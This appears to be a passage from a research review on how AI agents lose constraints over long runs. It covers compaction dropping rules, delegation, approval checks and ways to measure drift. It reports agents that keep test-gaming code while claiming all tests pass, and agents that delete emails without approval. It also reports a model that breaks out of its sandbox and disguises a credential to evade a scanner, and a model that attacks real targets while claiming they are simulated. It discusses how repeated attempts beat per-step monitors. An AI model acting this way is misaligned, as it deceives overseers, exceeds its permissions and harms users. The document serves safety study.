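| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% |

Most failures were in coding. The leading models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the finished code. The new model had often noticed the cheat. In one case, the earlier model had added a line that gave a wrong answer for one input so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the faulty test failing.

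Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed gave mixed results. The predecessor's edits to a test file survived in only 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code it had written specifically to pass a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. These models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, which may matter given how much reasoning helped in the earlier experiments. The experiment also measures whether a model repairs inherited work, which is harder than not making it worse.

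Actively continuing bad behavior is much rarer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether four Claude models running in Claude Code would sabotage research. None did so unprompted. When the record already contained sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. The institute considers these results less direct evidence than the unprompted tests because a model may never encounter such a record in practice, but it notes that this could happen when several models share a research project.

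### Separating length from pressure and history

The clearest evidence that length alone weakens behavior comes from Sinha and colleagues' error-free records, where smaller models became less accurate by turn 100 but the largest models hardly did. In ordinary coding work, *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that agents followed constraints less well over successive turns, and that compliance fell more for constraints in user messages than for those in the project's policy files. Part of that decline may have come from constraints that users added or revised along the way, so it can't be attributed to length alone. An instruction can also disappear from the context altogether, which is a different problem from losing influence while still visible.

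Giving an agent more chances to act does not necessarily make it break more rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents that received a message to continue whenever they stopped. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and test condition, agents whose message was a bare marker did not differ significantly in violations from agents left to stop on their own. Telling agents to persist until the work was finished did increase violations. It also raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41, but the longer runs cannot explain all of the added violations, because half occurred before the first message to continue.

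Under pressure, an agent can break a constraint even without a long run. In *Concordat* (2026), customer-service agents had to get an explicit yes before changing anything. With cooperative customers, an agent based on Claude Haiku followed this rule in all 50 tasks. When customers applied pressure, it broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent based on GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50 tasks. The large drift scores from the older trading agents and most of the violations in the coding study also depended on pressure.

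The takeover results and self-conditioning depend on a record that already contains the wrong behavior. Length matters indirectly, because a longer run has more chances for a first deviation to enter the record. Short tests that all begin with an empty record can estimate the chance of that first deviation but not what the agent will do after it. Developers can test what happens after a deviation without running 1,500 steps, by starting the agent from a record that already contains an outside edit and seeing whether it reports the edit, undoes it or makes another. The record needs to be realistic, and the files have to contain the edit too, since an agent may behave differently when its history does not match its environment.

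## Constraints lost in summaries, memory and delegation

At 500 tokens per step, the coding agent's 2,000-step job uses a million tokens, far more than many models can hold in context. The usual solution is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the software that runs the agent has a model summarize the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. If this happens every 160,000 tokens, the coding agent reaches its first compaction at about step 320 and has about six over the whole job. A 20-step test uses 10,000 tokens, far too few to trigger compaction.

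A summary written to keep a job going will cover the goal, the progress so far and the next step, so it can easily omit a prohibition that has not yet mattered. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 44 real coding sessions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often work out a forgotten feature from its own files, but those files may hold no record of a prohibition it has obeyed.

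### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. The agent, which ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, started deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The same workflow had run on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

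Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent running deletion commands while Yue told it three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. to stop.

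The cause is less certain than the behavior. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue, the user, said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the original instruction. She had some doubts about this diagnosis. According to Windows Central, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop.

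Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave a similar request to an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, compacted its context at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterward. The summary left out the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. These results make Yue's explanation plausible but can't confirm it. The message to continue came only after compaction, so it may account for some of the increase in deletions.

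### Governance Decay

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the same effect for a wider range of rules. In each of the nine tasks in Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, the agent gets a rule early in a session, then a stretch of ordinary work, and then a request it can't fulfill without breaking the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy forbids external email. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen tested seven models from seven families, running each task three times under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 runs in all. The table shows how often agents broke the rule in three of the conditions, with 27 runs per model in each.

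| Model | Rule never given | Rule in context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Whether agents broke the rule depended almost entirely on whether it survived the summary. They never broke it in the 90 compacted runs where a judge model found the rule still present, but did so in 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing. These runs cover five of the models and include some in which an attacker tried to get the rule dropped. Chen also edited summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

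GLM-5.1's perfect score came from its own good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. So a developer who tests an agent and then switches to a cheaper model for the summaries changes how well the agent keeps its rules, even though the acting model is the same.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. General safety tests mostly check norms of the second kind, so they would miss most of the increase.

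The 30% figure is good evidence of a mechanism but a poor estimate of how often deployed agents fail. Every run ended with a request that invited a violation, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. But most of the experiments compacted only once, and violations reached 78% after four rounds.

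Salle and colleagues found similar losses in longer and more realistic work. Their agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two by the tenth, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. Part of the increase over time may reflect which models compacted most often. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so these runs don't show that losing a rule led to breaking it.

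Wang and colleagues report an average survival rate of 17%, compared with 81% in the real sessions. They mostly tested small open-weight models and simple compression methods, and usually stated the rule once, at the start of a long and often unrelated conversation. The rate for a given agent probably depends heavily on the summarizing model and on how often the rule comes up during the work.

### One rule through a summary, a memory file and a brief

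Suppose a user starts the coding agent on a long cleanup job with the instruction "do not delete without approval". At the first compaction, the summary lists 60 obsolete files, two folders still to check, and the user's wish to have obsolete files removed, but omits the need for approval. Later the agent adds "User wants obsolete billing files removed" to a memory file, which the software loads at the start of future sessions. The next day, the agent gives one folder to a sub-agent, a separate agent with its own context, with the brief "Remove the obsolete files in the archive folder." The sub-agent deletes them. The summary, the memory file and the brief all described the goal fairly, but the sub-agent never saw the rule requiring approval.

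The memory file in this example turns a conditional request into a standing order. Zhan, Guo and colleagues call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), meaning that the memory keeps a claim but loses the limits on how the agent may use it. They found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and language model. According to the review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), labeling each memory with the authority it carries eliminated the unauthorized actions caused by authority collapse.

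Writing the rule into memory, as Yue's agent reported doing after the incident, helps only if the software restores it after each compaction. When Chen supplied a rule as a memory entry within the conversation, compaction still raised violations by 45 points. Compaction had no effect on rules in the system prompt, which the software preserved. Claude Code reloads most of its startup files after compaction, according to Anthropic's documentation, so a rule in one of those files is more likely to survive than one typed into the chat.

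A sub-agent is at a further disadvantage because it may never have seen the original conversation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that an ordinary sub-agent starts without the earlier context, while a "fork" inherits all of it. It advises users to state the permitted actions in every brief.

### Constraint drift between agents

In the position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call these failures "constraint drift", which they define as a safety rule's loss of practical force as it passes through memory, delegation, messages, tool use, record-keeping and optimization. In one of their examples, "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files". Their main proposal is that software should store important rules as signed records and check them before every critical action.

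The paper's one empirical study replays 4,979 recorded runs by teams of agents. Filtering only the final answers cut leaks of private data in those answers from 27% to 3%, but 69% of runs still leaked data somewhere, mostly in messages between agents. Also checking those messages and memory entries would have cut that 69% to about 6%. This is good evidence for checking more than the final answer, but the study measures leaked data, not how often a rule gets lost.

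Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, tested delegation directly on 600 office tasks. In each, the user allowed some preparation but reserved other actions for approval. For example, an agent might be allowed to draft a referral letter but not fax it. Across five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and networks of equals did so in 0.7%. In hierarchies, where supervisors pass work down to other agents, the overall rate was 11.7%, ranging from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also finished more of the work, 97% of tasks compared with about 86%.

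Lost rules explain only part of this. With Qwen3.7 Plus in the deepest hierarchy, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge model found the rule weakened or missing in only 1.3%. When Xu and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers, it missed about one loss in six, far too few to explain the difference. Many of these agents probably still had the rule in their context when they took the reserved action.

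The best evidence that briefs matter comes from a team with mixed models. The table averages the results over four hierarchies.

| Lead | Workers | Rule weakened or lost | Reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

The rule was missing from about half of Sol's briefs, but Sol workers were cautious enough that this rarely mattered. Nano workers overstepped more than twice as often under a Sol lead as under a Nano lead, though the two leads may also differ in other ways, such as how much work they delegate. Still, a developer who tested only an all-Sol team would have seen reserved actions in 1% of tasks and had no warning about the cheaper team of Nano workers under a Sol lead.

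### Keeping the rule in place

The simplest remedy is for the user to repeat the rule after compaction. In the inbox experiment, this reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. But the user has to know that compaction has happened, and there may be no one watching an overnight run.

Pinning automates the repetition. The software keeps the rule outside the conversation and inserts its exact words after every compaction. In ConstraintRot, this reduced violations from 30% to zero across all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, so they had not just become reluctant to act. Wang and colleagues also automated the selection of rules, using a small model that reads each user message and adds any rule it finds to a list. The list kept more than 90% of the rules. On questions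 with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

Violations seem to depend on whether the rule's original wording stays in the context. In Chen's results, cutting off the oldest messages led to more violations than summarizing them (38% against 26%), and a method that always kept the oldest message led to none. These results don't quite fit the suggestion in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes constraints to be lost.

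Pinning has limits. A forged operator notice purporting to replace the pinned policies raised violations from zero to 17%, and attaching a warning to the rule lowered this only to 10%. Pinning also requires an explicit rule for the software to quote, so it can't preserve unstated expectations. A model can still drift from a rule that remains visible. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) therefore treats pinning as a complement to enforcement in software, not a replacement.

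Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of enforcement. In one, a separate agent turned the user's original request into a permission for each tool, and the software checked every call against those permissions. This reduced reserved actions in every combination of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. In the other, each agent passed its permissions to the next and could narrow but never widen them. This eliminated reserved actions, but agents narrowed the permissions so much that the software blocked up to 54.5% of necessary calls. Permissions seem to degrade over repeated handoffs much as instructions do, so it is safer to check calls against the original request.

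### Tests that never trigger compaction

A careful test might catch the start of gradual drift, but compaction can remove a rule without warning. An agent whose context is compacted at step 320 can follow a rule perfectly up to step 319 and have no record of it at step 321. Running ten times as many 20-step tests would only make the developers more confident in a rate that stops applying at the first compaction. Yue's weeks of success with a small inbox were a test of this kind.

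Long tests can miss the problem too if they measure only whether the agent finishes the job. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same no matter how early compaction began, even though their summaries were losing rules.

Developers can trigger compaction even in a short task by lowering its threshold in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. But a short task probably understates how many rules compaction loses in a long one. Wang and colleagues found that up to about 90% of rules survived when the compacted text was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% on the same kind of material with the better of two prompts. A more realistic test would compact the records of full-length runs, check whether each summary still contains the rule, and then give the agent a request that tempts it to break the rule.

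## Approving single actions when the agent is persistent

Compaction can't remove a rule that software enforces from outside the agent. If a person or a program has to approve each tool call, the coding agent can forget the billing-folder rule and the check will still stop a direct edit outside that folder. But the check judges one action at a time, so how well it protects depends on what the agent does after a refusal. If the agent keeps looking for another way instead of giving up, it may face the check dozens of times in a long run, and only one attempt has to get through.

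### Repeated attempts

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) to review actions in place of the user. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of real actions in which the agent overstepped. An agent that tries to overstep once and stops when blocked succeeds 17% of the time. If it tries a different method after each block, and the classifier's misses are independent, its chance of succeeding rises to 31% after two attempts, 61% after five and 84% after ten.

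Treating the attempts as independent is a rough assumption. The check would probably block a near-copy of an action it had just blocked, but an agent that learns from each refusal could get through more often than independence would predict. To keep the risk from ten attempts at 17%, the miss rate would have to fall below 1.9%, and a check that strict would probably block far more legitimate work.

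People do worse than the classifier at blocking dangerous commands, and they get worse as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which isn't alarming in itself because most prompts are for safe, routine commands. But Anthropic also planted a dangerous command in the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. According to the developer website Hyrax, 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

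Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A developer who studied how well people supervise 20-step tasks would measure only the better, early rate. The exact figures may differ in ordinary work, because paid testers have less at stake than people working on their own projects.

Even a check that catches every forbidden action can fail if no single action is forbidden. A check that tests only whether each edit is inside the billing folder would approve every edit that goes into the nightly-build script described earlier. A longer run gives the agent more permitted steps to combine.

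### OpenAI's long-running model

Both problems appeared in the internal model that OpenAI described in July 2026. OpenAI had designed it to work autonomously for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they work in, they stopped and returned to the user. This model often kept trying, and it sometimes tried to act outside the sandbox.

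In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on posting there. The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it got around a restriction to do so.

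In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem from the servers that ran the evaluation. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognized it. It wrote openly, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so anyone who read the whole run would have known.

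OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behavior before the model went into use. A test that ended after ten minutes could not have distinguished a model that needs an hour to find a weakness from one that never looks for it. OpenAI noticed the problems because only a limited group was using the model and the company was monitoring them. It then paused access.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, on the principle that tests should resemble real runs in length and content. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behavior in use. The training mentioned earlier, which helps the model remember instructions, also kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert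 the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no numbers. It also notes that the model might not misbehave in the same way each time, because of randomness and imperfectly reconstructed environments. A replay may therefore go well because the model didn't try the bad action again. The replay also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

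The "low severity" label also deserves some caution. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, which is encouraging, but that is a short period and the group of users was small.

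Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 also left its intended scope during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) names persistence on a hard task as one cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. It overstepped in other runs even though it had what it needed to succeed within them.

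### When the check blocks legitimate work

Checks also block legitimate steps by mistake, and these errors accumulate in the same way. If a check wrongly blocks each legitimate step with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that a run of T steps goes uninterrupted is 0.99ᵀ. The table compares this with a rate of 0.4%, which Resilient Cyber gives as Anthropic's measured rate of false blocks on real traffic.

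| Steps in the run | Uninterrupted at 1% false blocks | Uninterrupted at 0.4% false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 20 | 82% | 92% |
| 200 | 13% | 45% |
| 2,000 | about 2 in a billion | 0.03% |

A developer who tested the 1% check on 10-step tasks would see nine runs in ten finish without interruption and might reasonably call it unobtrusive. In the 2,000-step job, the same check would wrongly block about 20 steps. If each step takes ten seconds, the first false block would come after about 17 minutes on average. If the agent then has to wait for someone who has gone to bed, most of the night's work won't get done. The check could wrongly block only about one step in 19,000 if 90% of 2,000-step runs are to finish uninterrupted.

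False blocks probably cluster around certain actions. A check might approve ordinary edits almost every time but keep blocking the command that runs the test suite. More runs would then go uninterrupted than the table shows, but a job that needed that command would stop repeatedly.

False blocks can also reduce safety. Users who dismiss 20 mistaken warnings are likely to pay less attention to the next one or turn the check off. A persistent agent may treat a false block like any other obstacle and look for a way around it.

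### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how checking each action affects safety and task success. It used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer, uses tools to change a database and must follow company policy. The 50 airline tasks involved changing reservations, and the 115 retail tasks involved managing orders.

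The study compared three designs. In the simplest, the agent's actions took effect immediately. The other two added a planning stage and a verifier, which could reject an action and send it back with a reason. One verifier used general rules about correct behavior, while the other also had explicit policy rules. The same language model played every role in a given run. There were 2,970 runs in total, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with three repetitions of each task.

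A run counted as a success if the database ended in the right state, and as a safe success if the agent also broke no rules. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that were successes, followed by the percentage that were safe successes.

| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier with general rules | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
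| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The verifiers hardly changed task success, and safe success stayed very low, although it rose a little for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. The main drawback was the extra computation, as runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. This is the "tax" in the title.

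Conversation length mattered for task success but not much for safety. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B had succeeded in 16.0% of runs by the fifth turn without a verifier and in 9.3% with the policy verifier, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the runs. GLM-4-9B needed longer. Without a verifier, its success rate rose from 14.7% at turn 10 to 28.7% at turn 30. In a separate test on retail tasks, Sah and colleagues varied GPT-OSS-20B's turn limit from 10 to 80. Success rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped rising, while safe success was about zero at every limit.

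That separate test is hard to interpret because success was far below the roughly 20% the same model achieved on retail tasks in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues cite randomness in the simulated customers, but repetitions of the main experiment varied by only a few percentage points, so something else may have differed. Even 80 turns is short compared with a job of 2,000 steps.

Safe success was low even though, by one measure, the verifier intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals on retail tasks. The verifier was poorly placed to catch most violations. In 93.7% of that model's retail runs, the agent used information it had made up, such as a customer identity. In one example, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent entered invented ones, and the test database accepted them. The verifier was instructed to approve every tool that looks up an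 identity, because agents need those tools to verify customers. Sah and colleagues propose having software reject any identifier that did not appear earlier in the run instead, which requires checking each step against the run's history.

They also conclude that agents recover badly after a block, with success rates ranging from 21% down to almost zero. But these agents usually failed even without a block. Runs with neither blocks nor tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with blocks but no tool errors. Success dropped sharply, to 7.7%, only in runs with both. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that checking each step can add overhead without producing compliant work, but weak evidence that blocking stops agents from succeeding.

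The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of the finding as very low because no one has replicated it, but still takes the study to show that a blocked agent will look for another plan that bypasses the check. The data don't fit that reading well. Agents often made up identifiers when there was no verifier to bypass, and in the 28 runs where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the reason was the same each time, so those agents were stuck. OpenAI's long-running model is much better evidence of an agent finding a way around a block.

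### Steps, whole runs and outcomes

The survey recommends policies that apply to the agent's whole plan as well as its single actions. Developers can also review the run in progress, as OpenAI does, or inspect the result at the end. These checks differ in what they can catch and how early.

| What the check examines | When it can act | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
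| Each step | Before the action takes effect | A forbidden edit, email or deletion | Harm built from permitted steps |
| The run so far | Partway through, after some actions have taken effect | Repeated attempts to get past a block, or steps that add up to something forbidden | Harm that a single action does before the review |
| The outcome | After the run | A bad final state, however the agent reached it | Broken rules that leave no trace in the final state |

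Only a check on the step itself can stop an irreversible action in time. OpenAI quickly closed the model's post on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. An outcome check can also approve a run that broke the rules. In 22.7% of runs without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B left the airline database in the right state, but it broke a rule in every one of those runs.

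Reviewing many steps at once can reduce false alarms, because the chance of one grows with each decision the monitor makes. A monitor that reviews the 2,000-step job every 100 steps makes 20 decisions. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 82% of runs go uninterrupted, the same as for a 20-step run with a check on every step. But the agent can take up to 100 steps before the monitor reviews them.

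People may also judge plans more carefully than single actions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only about 3% of permission prompts. Some of that difference must exist because plans need changing more often than routine commands do. But a plan approved at the start can't cover everything that happens by step 900. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes that an agent should need new authorization whenever its task changes materially, and that the surrounding system should decide whether a new action is permitted. The coding agent would need new authorization, for example, if it moved from fixing a billing bug to rewriting a shared library. The hard part is detecting the change when the agent describes the new work as part of the old.

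A reviewer who relies on the agent's own reasoning has a similar problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. They cite Anthropic's analysis of another incident, in which the model's reasoning made its behavior look acceptable, so the company's monitor would probably not have flagged it. OpenAI's model was easier to catch because it wrote openly that it was getting around the scanner.

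Järviniemi and colleagues also restarted the most serious run in a simulation, from just before the attack, and added evidence that the target was a real person to the model's summary of its work. With about four additions, Mythos 5 correctly said more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked even when they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5's answers were much better than its actions, so a separate copy of the model, asked only whether the next step is in scope, might block a step that the working copy would take.

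## Measuring deviation from the reference during a run

To find out whether the coding agent strays further from its reference at step 1,500 than at step 15, developers need a measurement that means the same thing at both steps. They have to choose a reference, a quantity to compare and a way to count time, and decide whether a deviation still counts after the agent repairs it. Different reasonable choices can lead developers to opposite conclusions about the same run.

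### Reference, quantity and clock

A baseline run is often the easiest reference to obtain. The trading experiments, for example, compared each agent with the same agent in a market without pressure. This isolates the effect of the pressure but misses any fault common to both runs. A stronger model can serve as a reference at every step, though it has its own faults and may drift too. Skilled humans are usually the reference developers care about most, but few would work through 2,000 steps to provide a comparison. A written rule is easy to check but covers only the cases its author anticipated.

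Comparing next-step probabilities can reveal a shift before the agent does anything different. However, developers need access to both models' probabilities, and even a harmless change of wording counts as deviation. Comparing actions avoids the second problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and compared how often each type of action occurred and in what order. If one run reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, while another runs the tests, edits and then reads, the frequencies are identical but the actions differ in two of the three positions. Agents were much more consistent in frequency than in order. Order can matter a great deal for the coding agent, since tests that run before an edit don't check it.

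Developers can also compare the state of the environment, such as which files have changed, or only the final outcome. Neither comparison includes the steps the agent took to get there.

The unit used to measure a run's length can change how fast the agent appears to drift. One real coding session contained 1,242 user turns but 9,643 agent steps, almost eight steps per turn. If later turns contain more steps, an agent that deviates at a constant rate per step will seem to get worse from turn to turn. Tokens suit effects that depend on context length, including compaction, while tool calls suit counts of forbidden actions. Hours mostly reflect the speed of the hardware. Recording all of these units takes almost no effort.

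### One ten-step run, two scores

Suppose the coding agent edits two files outside the billing folder at steps 3 and 4, notices its mistake, and restores them at steps 7 and 8.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized edits so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside files now altered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

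In another run, the agent stays inside the folder for nine steps and then edits one file outside it at step 10. The first run has the worse cumulative score, 2 to 1, while the second has the worse current-state score, 1 to 0. If the software also counts the two restorations as outside edits, cleaning up worsens the first run's cumulative score from 2 to 4.

A third option is to add up the current-state score over all the steps, which gives 8 for the first run and 1 for the second. *SPASM* (2026) uses such a sum for simulated characters in conversation. At each turn it measures how far a character's answers have moved from those it gave before the conversation began, then takes the area under the curve of these distances.

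The final state hides a real risk if another program could have read the altered files between steps 3 and 8, but it may be all that matters if nobody uses the project until the job ends. The choice makes no difference for irreversible actions such as sending an email, which both scores keep counting. Of the two trading scores, only Menon and colleagues' allowed full recovery.

### What a correct outcome can hide

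*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) measured how often agents do a job correctly but unsafely. It tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as arranging an appointment or checking a bill, in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and acts). Most tasks had separate criteria for correctness and safety. In one task, the agent could use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but revealing the entry in its reply broke a safety criterion.

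Of 53,100 runs, 26,151 met every correctness criterion and would have counted as successes under an outcome score. Of these, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. The rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-6 Astra to 20.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The exact rate is doubtful. Human annotators who checked a sample of the automated judge's decisions agreed with 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures. Some safety criteria also fail an answer for leaving something out, so they partly measure completeness. For 86 of the 100 tasks, the judge graded only the final workspace, so it would have missed any violation the agent later undid. The runs were also short, with medians from 1.3 minutes in the fastest harness to 2.9 in the slowest. ShellBench is good evidence that agents can produce correct results without complying with safety criteria, even in short jobs, but it doesn't show whether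 the gap between correctness and compliance widens in long ones.

### How much an agent varies anyway

Two runs of the same agent on the same task usually differ, so some of the distance between an agent and its reference is chance. Rabanser and colleagues treat this variation as one of four dimensions of reliability. The others are robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety. They define twelve metrics in all. Outcome consistency on a task, for example, is

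(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score only 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using GAIA's research questions and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though the models became much more capable. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways. Safety was kept out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

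These metrics describe complete runs, so they can't show when in a run an agent changed. To find out, developers could compare the agent's action frequencies late in a run, such as in steps 1,401 to 1,500, with the reference's over the same steps of the same job. This would be fairer than comparing the agent's late steps with its own steps 1 to 100, because an agent naturally reads more files at the start of a job and runs more tests near the end. The difference from the reference would count as drift only if it exceeded the usual difference between two runs of the reference.

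### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. At each turn t, they compared the model under test with GPT-4.1, giving both the same conversation so far. Their measure, Dₜ, is KL(test model || GPT-4.1), the same direction as KL(agent || reference). They describe its movement with a simple equation:

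Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + noise − effect of any reminder

Here g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence. If g pulls high values down and low values up, the divergence settles around an equilibrium D*. With no reminders and noise of at most ε per turn, they give the bound

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ × |D₀ − D*| + ε/(1 − λ)

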